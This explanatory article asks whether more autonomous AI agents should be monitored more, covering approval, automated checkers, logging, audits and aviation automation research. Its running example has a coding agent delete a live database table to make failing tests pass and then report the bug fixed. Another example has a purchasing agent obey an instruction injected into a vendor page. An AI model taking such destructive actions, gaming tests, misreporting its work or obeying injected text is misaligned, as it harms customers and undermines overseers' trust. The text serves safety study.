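# Should more autonomous AI agents be monitored more?

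## What kinds of supervision can an AI agent have?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions. A chatbot writes a reply that a person can then act on, whereas an agent can itself run code, edit files, fill in a web form or send an email. An agent usually consists of a large language model and ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, so that the model can choose a next step. The term has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces disagreement over the word back to the 1970s and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, still define it differently. Tool use is the feature that matters for supervision, because a mistake made with a tool changes something in the world without a person having to act on it first.

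Programmers took up agents first. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of about a million sampled actions. Coding agents usually stopped before running a command so that a person could approve or reject it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Since then, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), software makes that decision in new sessions on the company's main subscription plans. Agents therefore do more work that no person has approved step by step, and it is an open question whether they should be monitored more or less as a result. "Monitoring" and "autonomy" each cover several things, which are easiest to tell apart in a single job.

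### One task, six places to supervise it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that logs customers out of the mobile app when they reset their password. The agent reads the code and draws up a plan to change how the app stores login sessions, add a test, and run all the tests. Then, using one tool at a time, it edits two files, downloads a newer version of a library and runs the tests. Some tests fail because of old session records, so the agent deletes the table that holds them. The table belongs to the live service, so every customer is logged out. The tests now pass, and the agent reports that the bug is gone.

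Each single use of a tool, such as one edit or one command, is an action. Supervision can enter the job at six points.

| Kind of supervision | Who judges | When | What they see | What it can do about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The user | Before any change | The intended steps | Prevent it, if the harm is in the plan |
| Per-action approval | The user | Before an action | The exact command or edit | Prevent it |
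| Automated checker | Software, usually a language model | Before an action | The command and part of the session so far | Prevent it |
| Background monitoring | A person or software | While the agent works | Actions as they happen | Interrupt it |
| Logging | Nobody | Throughout | Nothing yet; the log stores requests, actions and results | Nothing alone, but an audit may depend on it |
| Audit | A person or software | After the work | The log or the finished result | Reveal it |

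A wrong approach is easiest to catch at plan approval, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent in Claude Code's plan mode may read files and run exploratory commands, but in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user accepts a written plan. The user can also rewrite the plan or send it back. Plan approval would not have saved the session table, because the plan listed "run the tests" and the deletion came up only after the tests had failed.

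With per-action approval, the agent would have shown the developer the deletion command and waited for an answer before running it. The developer would still have had to read the command and recognise the live database, which people in experiments often fail to do. Approval can be limited to certain actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products and found three command-line agents that asked before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands, while four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. A single approval can also cover many actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session (OpenAI, 2026).

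An automated checker answers the same question in the user's place. Claude Code's checker is a second language model. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder skip it, and nearly everything else needs its approval. When Claude Code sends an action for checking, the checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the results of those actions, because they could contain hostile text, from a web page for example, that manipulates it. So in the example it would receive the deletion command without the preceding error messages. Anthropic's default rules would probably stop the command anyway, since they block the agent from deleting a resource that stores data, such as a database, if the agent did not create it in that session and the user did not name it. After three blocks in a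 row, or twenty in a session, the checker pauses and the user has to answer the questions again.

Background monitoring lets the agent's actions run while a person follows its work live or software scans the actions as they arrive. Either steps in only when something looks wrong. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, call this real-time monitoring. In the example, the table is gone before anyone can react, but a watcher who can stop the agent might still keep it from doing the same to a second table. Without a way to stop the agent, monitoring amounts to an audit done soon after each action. Staufer and colleagues found pause or stop controls in the documentation of 20 of their 30 products, and they list four that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

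A log is a stored record of what the agent saw, did and had permission to do. Ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. Codex can also record the user's requests, the approval decisions, the results of each tool and the network connections that its proxy allowed or blocked. The developer's company could use such a record to establish that nobody had asked for the deletion.

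An audit, which is a review of the log or of the finished work, could catch the deletion only if it included the log. A developer who reads the code changes before releasing them is also auditing, but would find only two sensible edits and a new test, because the deletion left no trace in the code. Within OpenAI, when security software on a computer raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reads the Codex logs from around the event and sends its analysis to the security team, who separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need escalation. Whether this counts as background monitoring or as an audit depends on how quickly the alert comes.

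Discovering a problem after the fact is more useful if someone can still undo the damage. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a version-controlled repository, where an earlier version is always available, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process.

### What makes one agent more autonomous than another

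An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it decides what to do, and how, without a person's direction. The same model can be much more autonomous in one deployment than in another. For example, a developer may approve each of an agent's commands in the morning, then leave it running alone overnight. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's oversight habits and the product's design.

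Some definitions of autonomy make it hard to ask whether more autonomous agents should be monitored more, because they define autonomy by the level of supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scoring scheme for organisations, rates autonomy as low if a person must be involved in every action and high if the agent runs with no real-time oversight. On that scale, an agent under close live watch cannot be highly autonomous. It is better to split autonomy into parts that one can describe without saying who is watching.

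One part is how long an agent runs before it stops for a person. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, from when the agent starts on an instruction to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Anthropic concedes that length is an imperfect measure, since a faster model does the same work in less time.

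Another part is the freedom to choose the method. An agent told "Change the timeout on line 40 to 60 seconds" has almost no such freedom, while one told "customers get logged out, please fix it" can decide nearly everything about how to do the work.

The last part is reach, meaning which files, accounts, passwords and networks the agent can access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead treats reach as part of "agency" and uses "autonomy" for the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. Its example is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can access only a calculator. That agent is very autonomous in the paper's sense but can do almost no damage. By contrast, the agent in the password story may have worked for only four minutes, but it was free to choose its method and had a connection to the live database.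 Liu and colleagues allow for such cases by scoring reach, authority to act and reversibility separately, and a top score on any one puts the agent in the highest risk tier.

### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation are decades older than language models. The one most used for AI agents, by Feng and colleagues, sorts agents by what is left for the user to do. To show that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and give the agent the same request at each level, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

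1. Operator: the user plans and carries out the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request.
2. Collaborator: the two share a plan that the user can edit. The agent reads the literature, the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge along the way. The user can comment and pause the agent but cannot take over.
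4. Approver: the agent displays its plan for information only. It comes back when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance for a password or for a yes to the format of the report.
5. Observer: the agent produces the whole report by itself. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The name "approver" can be misleading, because the user at level 4 hears from the agent only occasionally and does not approve every action. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy on this scale, however capable it is. At level 5, where autonomy is greatest, the user can only watch the agent and shut it down in an emergency.

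Products rarely keep to one level. Staufer and colleagues rated ordinary chat at level 1, but the "deep research" function of the same kind of product at levels 3 to 5. They rated browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people typically design an agent by hand with some AI assistance (levels 1 and 2), then leave it to run at levels 3 to 5, where an incoming email can trigger it with nobody present.

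### What an agent can do and what it may do

A junior accountant may be competent to approve a large payment and still need a manager's signature. Zheng and colleagues, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, use the same separation of ability from authority in a procedure for setting an AI agent's autonomy. Reviewers first rate the agent's technical capability on a five-level scale, and this rating limits how much autonomy it can have. They then choose its autonomy level, on a second five-level scale, by considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who is accountable for them. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the application needs a redesign.

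The nicknames for the levels of allowed autonomy describe the human's role: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on, mind off. The main change is from "eyes on" to "mind on", where people stop supervising the agent's steps and rely on goals and limits they set beforehand. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at "eyes on" or lower. A very capable agent can be allowed little autonomy, and a weaker one can be allowed more within a narrow task.

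An agent can be limited by rules or by technical barriers. Its scope is what someone has authorised it to change, and "leave the database alone" is a rule about scope, which the agent can break. A sandbox is a technical barrier, an enclosed environment that limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's Codex keeps the two separate, with a sandbox mode that determines what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. A user can choose a policy under which Codex never stops to ask and still keep it inside the sandbox. A sandbox is not a kind of supervision, because it involves no judgement about any particular action, but it does determine how much there is to supervise. The agent in the password story had the skill and access to delete the table but not the authority, and nothing enforced that limit.

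### Two readings of "more monitoring"

Someone who calls for more monitoring of an agent may want it to stop and ask more often, or want someone to check more of its work. Per-action approval does both, because every check is also an interruption, but other kinds of supervision can do one without the other.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) compares manual approval with review by a separate AI agent, using figures from inside OpenAI. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 crossed its boundary. Under manual approval, each of these would have stopped the work until the user answered. The AI reviewer allowed 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route by itself after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.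 Interruptions fell from 720 to 3 while the number of actions reviewed stayed the same, although the AI reviewer's judgement may not be equal to the user's.

More than 720 of the actions could be monitored. The reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues call for additional monitoring there to catch a model that hides its intentions. If a company had software scan the logs of all 10,000 actions, it would monitor far more of the agent's work than the user who approved 720 by hand, but the agent would still stop only three times unless the scan raised an alarm. Other users are prompted at every command and click yes without reading it, so the agent stops often but is monitored very little.

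## Why might more autonomy call for more monitoring, or for less?

A user who reads and approves each of an agent's actions can stop the bad ones and see how the agent is doing the job. Without these approvals, the agent works faster but the user knows less about what it is doing, which is an argument for more monitoring. However, people often stop approving each action because the agent has made few mistakes, and that record can also be an argument for monitoring it less.

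### Less information, more actions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an invented example of what a company can miss. A manufacturer lets a purchasing agent reorder supplies on its own, up to 50,000 rupees an order. One day a vendor's catalogue page includes an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from that vendor forty times before the monthly review, at 20% above the market price. If a buyer had approved each order, the missing quotes might have stood out on the first day. Economists call this problem hidden action, meaning that whoever delegates a job sees the outcome but not the steps and reasoning behind it.

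Checking the finished work more carefully would not fully make up for the loss. In the password story, for example, the finished code was fine and the damage was elsewhere. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people need to assess an agent's operations while it runs, because AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that a review of outputs does not detect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that regulators shift their focus from isolated outputs after the event to behaviour they can observe as it happens.

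But users who were clicking yes without reading the prompts lose almost no information when the prompts stop. Mitchell and colleagues also write that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, so the missing information may have to come from something other than a person reading everything.

An agent that doesn't wait for a person takes more actions, and each is another chance to do harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a calculation that banks use for loan losses. If every action has the same small chance p of being harmful, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one harmful action among T actions is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For a long session of 400 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, that is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%.

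For 800 actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 55%. Nagaraj and Lee describe the rise as faster than proportional, but by their formula it is slower. The expected number of harmful actions rises in exact proportion, from 0.4 for 400 actions to 0.8 for 800, and is the better figure to use when each harmful action does its own damage.

In practice, an agent's actions aren't independent. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a small mistake early in a long task, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, can stay in the agent's working material, where later steps reuse it as if it were correct. Agents then tend to patch the latest symptom instead of rechecking the assumption behind it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual search for a related pattern, in which an agent repeats earlier mistakes until the run fails. Roughly 20% of failures looked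 like this on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text), and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). These figures are rough because whether a single step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the chance of harm per action rises as the run goes on. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 for the first 200 actions and 3 in 1,000 for the next 200. The expected number of harmful actions is then 0.8, the same as for 800 actions at the lower rate. But mistakes don't have to compound. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) argues that success on long tasks depends less and less on the model and more on the software around it, including how that software catches failures before they compound. Catching failures this way is itself a kind of monitoring, so this is hardly an argument for less monitoring.

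Finally, harm grows while nobody notices it. Suppose the purchasing agent places two orders every working day, each at its limit and 20% above the market price. Each order wastes about 8,300 rupees. By the monthly review, forty orders have wasted about 333,000 rupees, whereas a daily review would stop the waste at about 17,000, even though the agent is equally easy to mislead in both cases. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing bad orders based on that page until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

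All of this fits into one formula:

Expected undetected harm = actions × chance of harm per action × loss × (1 − share caught in time)

The loss is the average damage from one uncaught harmful action. A more autonomous agent takes more actions, accumulating errors can raise the chance of harm, and when the response is slow, a smaller share of harmful actions is caught in time. If nothing else changes, monitoring has to improve just to keep harm from rising.

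Nagaraj and Lee split the chance that harm is "caught in time" into the chance that someone detects it soon enough and the chance that they can then repair it. A team that detects 80% of harmful actions soon enough and can repair half of those catches 40% in time. If an agent has sent customers' data to a stranger, nobody can repair the leak, so the share caught in time is zero however quickly someone detects it. Only a check before the action, or removing the agent's ability to send the data, could have prevented the leak. So for irreversible harm, the case for more monitoring supports those two measures but gives little support to better alarms.

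The formula also multiplies averages, which understates the expected harm when its factors rise together. An attacker who hijacks an agent may make it misbehave, suppress its logs and widen its permissions at once. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee that used illustrative numbers, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

### A more reliable agent with more to do

A company chooses agents that have done well to run unattended overnight. This fits the recommendation in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that agents earn their autonomy. The most autonomous agents would then also have the lowest chance of harm per action, and an hour spent watching them would reveal fewer problems than an hour spent watching a worse agent.

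Monitoring also costs money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the costs can be significant and that oversight can undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works by itself. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an economic model in which a person checks only the last in a chain of steps done by AI, so a company can save on checking by making the chain longer. This works only if all damage shows up in the last step.

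Darapaneni and colleagues put the cost of review and the cost of harm into one expression. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β a measure of how strongly unreviewed errors spread. The expected cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the company should review every action when h is greater than c and none when h is smaller. If they do spread, it minimizes its costs by leaving a share (c − h)/(2βh) of actions unreviewed, provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1.5, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm, h, is 0.3 of the review cost, c. That share is 8% when the harm is 0.8 of the review cost, and zero when the harm exceeds it.

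Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the model's quantities in a real deployment, and the model assumes that reviewed actions never do harm. It still shows why leaving a low-stakes agent mostly unmonitored can be reasonable. But it gives only a cost per action, and the total may be high for an agent that no longer waits for people, because it may take far more actions.

Suppose an attended agent takes 50 actions a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, and an unattended agent takes 2,000 a day, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance. A harmful action by either agent causes the same loss.

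| | Attended agent | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 50 | 2,000 |
| Chance of harm per action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Expected harmful actions a day | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Share caught in time | 50% | 95% |
| Harmful actions a day that get through | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The unattended agent is four times as reliable per action but causes ten times as many harmful actions, one every two days instead of one every twenty. If the company used to catch half of them, it must now catch 95% to let through no more than before. Even catching half would take more work, because there are more actions to review. At 30 seconds per action, a person needs 25 minutes a day to review the attended agent and nearly 17 hours to review the unattended one.

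One could object that the unattended agent does forty times as much work. Forty attended agents doing the same work would cause two harmful actions a day, so the unattended agent is safer for a given amount of work. That is a good reason to prefer it if the company needs 2,000 actions a day anyway. But if the company runs 2,000 only because it no longer has to wait for approvals, total harm rises. The extra work may justify that harm, but the number of customers who lose their data depends on the total number of harmful actions.

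The conclusion reverses if reliability rises faster than volume. Here volume rose fortyfold, so the chance of harm per action would have to fall below 1 in 40,000. At 1 in 100,000, the unattended agent would cause 0.02 harmful actions a day, so the company could stop monitoring it and still let through fewer than the 0.025 a day it let through before.

But it would have to know that the agent was this good. To be 95% confident that the chance of harm per action is below 1 in 40,000, it would need to see about 120,000 harmless actions in a row. That takes more than six years at 50 actions a day, or two months at 2,000 a day. Someone also has to check that those actions were harmless, so the argument from reliability still requires monitoring at the start.

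*Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should depend only on its raw success rate, not on its success rate after corrections, because the corrected rate also reflects the reviewer's diligence. If an agent would do harm once in 1,000 actions and a reviewer catches half of those cases, the corrected record shows harm only once in 2,000 actions. If a company removes the reviewer because of that record, the rate of harm will double.

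An agent's good record may also stop predicting how it will behave. Nagaraj and Lee warn that attackers adapt to defenses that have worked against them, and that a system may behave differently when it can detect a test. A low error rate also doesn't mean that the agent will fix the errors it still makes. *The Horizon Gap* cites a 2025 comparison in which a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%. The weaker model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the figures may not hold for current agents. AI control researchers take the stricter position that safeguards should work even if the agent cannot be trusted.

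### Confining the agent instead of watching it

A company can also reduce the damage from each harmful action by limiting what the agent can reach. Suppose the unattended agent works on a copy of the customer database, and each harmful action does a tenth as much damage as before. Its 0.5 harmful actions a day then do as much damage as the attended agent's 0.05, so catching half of them is enough again. If the damage per action falls to a hundredth, the company could catch none of them and suffer only a fifth of the damage that used to get through.

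*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that people approve the boundaries of an agent's authority instead of each action, as institutions do when they delegate by setting rules. The agent can take actions inside the boundary alone, must ask about actions at the boundary, and must refuse actions outside it or refer them to someone. The more severe an action's possible consequences, the more confident the system has to be that the action is inside the boundary. For the purchasing agent, the boundary might be a limit of 10,000 rupees an order instead of 50,000, which would cut the possible overpayment to a fifth as long as the agent didn't place more orders. The lower limit and a daily review together would cut it from about 333,000 rupees to about 3,300.

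Some boundaries are less firm than a spending limit. If the rule is "don't contact customers about sensitive matters", a model has to judge whether an email breaks it, and it can get this wrong. An agent may also have more access than it appears to have on paper. Nagaraj and Lee point to unused permissions and hidden routes to higher privileges, which tend to matter only once an attacker has found them.

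The main drawback of confinement is that it makes an agent less useful. An agent that can only touch a copy of the database can't repair the live one. Code that it writes in a sandbox has to be released before it helps any customer, and any mistakes in the code are released too. Actions that the job requires and that can do serious damage therefore still need a check. Confinement works best for preventing actions the job doesn't require, such as deleting tables during a job about password resets.

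### Judging results instead of steps

Employers had to decide how closely to watch workers with more autonomy long before AI agents existed. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, argues that they tend to watch such workers less and judge their results more. The example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions there, checks what the manager does and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters doesn't know what the manager should be doing, and it would learn little from seeing that the manager is busy. So it lets the manager decide and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

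The simplest version of the model has two possible tasks, whose payoffs vary around the same average with a standard deviation of σ. The manager knows which one is better and headquarters doesn't. If headquarters picks, it gets the average. If the manager picks the better task, the company gains σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. But a manager free to choose might pick the more enjoyable task, so the company must pay by results, and measuring results costs more than measuring effort. Say that it costs an extra $200,000. When σ is $100,000, a free choice is worth only about $56,000 and headquarters should give the orders. When σ is $1 million, the choice is worth about $560,000 and the company should delegate. (The full model also subtracts a small amount for the manager's lost enjoyment.)

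Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. Prendergast lists eight studies of franchising, an arrangement in which the person running a shop makes more of the decisions and has pay closely tied to results. All eight found franchising more common where head office would have trouble monitoring the shop directly, for example because it was far away. Studies of how executives' pay varies with risk are much less clear. Three found stronger incentives in riskier settings, three found weaker ones and five found no relationship.

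Part of the argument applies easily to AI agents. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug that logs customers out is in the same position as headquarters with a project in Armenia. The developer may not know which fix is best, and so can't usefully judge every edit, but can check afterwards whether customers stay logged in.

But results influence the manager's choices only because the manager expects to be paid for them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that pay and penalties will work on AI agents, which don't necessarily care about money. Programming them to care about it could create the conflicts of interest that incentives are meant to solve. AI agents also often fail because they are not competent at the task, and a bonus doesn't help with that. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that incentive pay "has no purchase" on AI agents, which leaves human review and built-in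 limits. Judging the results of a job can still help a company decide whether to retrain, restrict or replace the agent, but that only affects the next job.

However, a company can pay the agent's provider based on results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment on a service that may send a customer's request to a cheaper, weaker model without telling the customer. The customer pays $0.03 for a long answer. If the answer is short, the customer sends it to an expensive model for comparison and pays $0.47 if it does well. They calculate that this contract makes it worthwhile for the provider to use the best of three models, and leaves the customer 14% better off than the best simpler contract they tried.

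Such a contract could give a provider a reason to build a more careful agent, but it wouldn't restrain the agent during a job unless the agent's choices responded to the payment. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) says designers should measure whether this condition holds, since a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it.

Even with a manager who can be paid, the argument depends on a good measure of results. Prendergast gives the example of a hospital that judges surgeons by their patients' death rates, which may lead them to avoid risky patients. If such tricks are easier in uncertain settings, the conclusion can reverse, and it may be worth monitoring both the work and the results. Coding agents can have the same problem. The agent in the password story made its tests pass by deleting the records that caused the failures, and an agent with more freedom has more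 ways to do something similar.

Prendergast also describes an arrangement for moderately uncertain settings, in which the employer rules out the worst options, lets the worker choose among the rest and keeps watching the work. This suits AI agents better than full freedom with pay by results. The developer in the password story couldn't have said which way of storing login sessions was best, but could have ruled out in advance any fix that deleted live data. A monitor can check for breaches of a rule like that without judging whether each edit was wise, and the developer can judge the quality of the fix by its results.

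## What does research on pilots and plant operators show?

Pilots have supervised autopilots for decades, and chemical plant operators have done the same with automatic controllers. Psychologists have used simulators to study what people in these jobs miss. The results apply mostly to approving an AI agent's actions in advance and to monitoring it live, and people are worse at both than one might expect.

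### From steering to supervising

Researchers call this work supervisory control, in which a person instructs, watches and corrects an automated system that performs the task. Some of the early theory comes from work on undersea robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could fully replace them, so engineers gave remote-controlled arms a little autonomy.

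In one system at MIT, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by guiding it to the nut and entering a short program to grip, turn by 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. After that, the operator could start the whole routine by pressing a button. The arm fits well with an early definition of supervisory control, in which the machine acts independently only for short periods and under restricted conditions.

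*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six jobs for the supervisor. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reduces these to five stages by counting noticing a failure as part of monitoring. Other researchers revised the five stages for coding agents in 2026.

| Stage | What a pilot does | A typical error |
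|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides how to carry out an instruction from air traffic control | Misjudges how the automation will respond |
| Teach | Enters the heading, altitude or route | Enters the wrong data |
| Monitor | Checks that the aircraft is doing what it should | Misses a deviation |
| Intervene | Corrects the automation or takes over | Doesn't know what is wrong or how to fix it |
| Learn | Applies the experience to later flights | Draws the wrong lesson |

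Olson, a US Air Force officer, illustrates the errors with crashes. Near Strasbourg in 1992, a crew tried to program a 3.0-degree descent, but the autopilot was in a different mode and interpreted the entry as 3,300 feet per minute. On the way to Cali in 1995, a crew meant to fly to Rozo and entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost all the way round among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice. At Nagoya in 1994, a copilot accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot was set to climb, and they never worked out what was working against them. The crash killed 264 people.

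According to Olson, pilots in automated cockpits make fewer wrong control movements than before, but they more often fail to act when they should. The developer in the password story likewise failed to step in.

### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank are best known for a scale of ten levels, which describes how a person and a computer can divide up a decision. In the wording that researchers now usually quote, it runs roughly as follows:

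1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
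10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

An agent that needs approval for each action is at level 5. An agent under background monitoring is at about level 7, because its actions appear on someone's screen after it takes them. An agent whose log people read only when they have a question is at level 8. The scale applies to a single decision, so an agent can be at several levels within one job. For example, a coding agent may read files at level 8 but need approval, at level 5, to delete one.

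The scale has had many critics, partly because it treats more automation as always meaning less human control. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four types of function a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, work out a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver the drug through an automated pump. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

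The coding agent in the password story performed all four functions. It read the code and error messages, concluded that old session records were making the tests fail, decided to delete them, and ran the command. If the developer had been approving each action, they would have stepped in between the third function and the fourth. The agent would already have decided what to look at, what it meant and what to do, and the developer would have been judging its conclusion without having done the work behind it.

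### Asking permission and waiting for a veto

Aviation researchers use the term "management by consent" for automation that may not act until the pilot agrees. Under "management by exception", the automation can start an action by itself, and the pilot steps in only to stop it. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 of the scale, and choosing between them is similar to choosing between approving each of an AI agent's actions and monitoring the agent in the background.

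Consent seems the safer of the two because nothing happens until a person approves it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether that approval is informed. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in. Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish conflicts over goals, such as a clearance with incompatible instructions, from conflicts over implementation, where the clearance is sound but the automation carries it out inappropriately.

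The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially when they were short of time, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

Olson's paper describes such a miss in a 1999 simulator study, in which some pilots had a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. One clearance was to descend to an altitude that was actually above the aircraft. Pilots with the automatic system were less likely to notice, because they had a poorer idea of their current altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some responded late or wrongly, for example by looking for a fault in the autopilot.

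Research that Olson cites found that pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments, but look at particular readings to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. This helps explain why they miss extra actions. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot changes the runway, and pilots often don't notice because they have no reason to look. The developer in the password story might have made the same mistake with a request to "reset the test data and rerun the tests". The tests would have rerun as expected, and nothing on the screen would have drawn attention to the live customers.

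All eight descents contained a conflict, whereas conflicts are uncommon on real flights. A pilot who has found two or three in a row has a reason to look for the next one, so the experiment may well make human approval look more effective than it is.

In an earlier survey by the same two researchers, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. But they moved towards management by exception when they imagined heavy workload, severe time pressure or an unimportant task. Letting automation handle unimportant tasks is sensible, but time pressure creates a harder problem. Pilots who are short of time are less willing to be asked and less likely to spot a problem when they are. Asking them more often would take time they don't have, but the conflict would remain if they weren't asked.

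The pilots had also seen both arrangements go wrong. About 78% said automation had surprised them at some point, and many found it too easy to override, too hard to override, or both.

### Why people watch badly

If approval is unreliable, one alternative is to let the machine work while an alert person watches, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained what is wrong with this plan in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She points out that designers often automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, and then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

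Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Reliable machines make this problem worse because they rarely fail, which leaves operators with little to see. Bainbridge concludes that people cannot watch for rare faults and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken, and that is also a rare fault.

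Managers have long tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but this doesn't work very well because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "yes" on a permission request takes even less thought.

A person monitoring a machine also needs to know what it should be doing. Bainbridge calls monitoring an impossible task when the computer was chosen because it makes better decisions than a person. The computer takes more factors into account, and does so faster, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If operators are to follow the decisions in detail, the computer must work by a method and at a speed they can follow, even if a better method exists.

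Automation can also hide trouble. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault holds the readings steady until it can't correct any further. Olson describes a China Airlines 747 that lost power in an engine off San Francisco. The autopilot kept the wings level by applying more and more force, which the crew could not easily see. When they switched it off, the control inputs they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. The passing tests in the password story similarly hid a problem.

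Operators' skills fade without practice, yet they usually have to take over in abnormal situations that call for more skill than usual. They also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to do this, whereas someone responding to an alarm has to act with much less knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in training. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

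### Other work makes it worse

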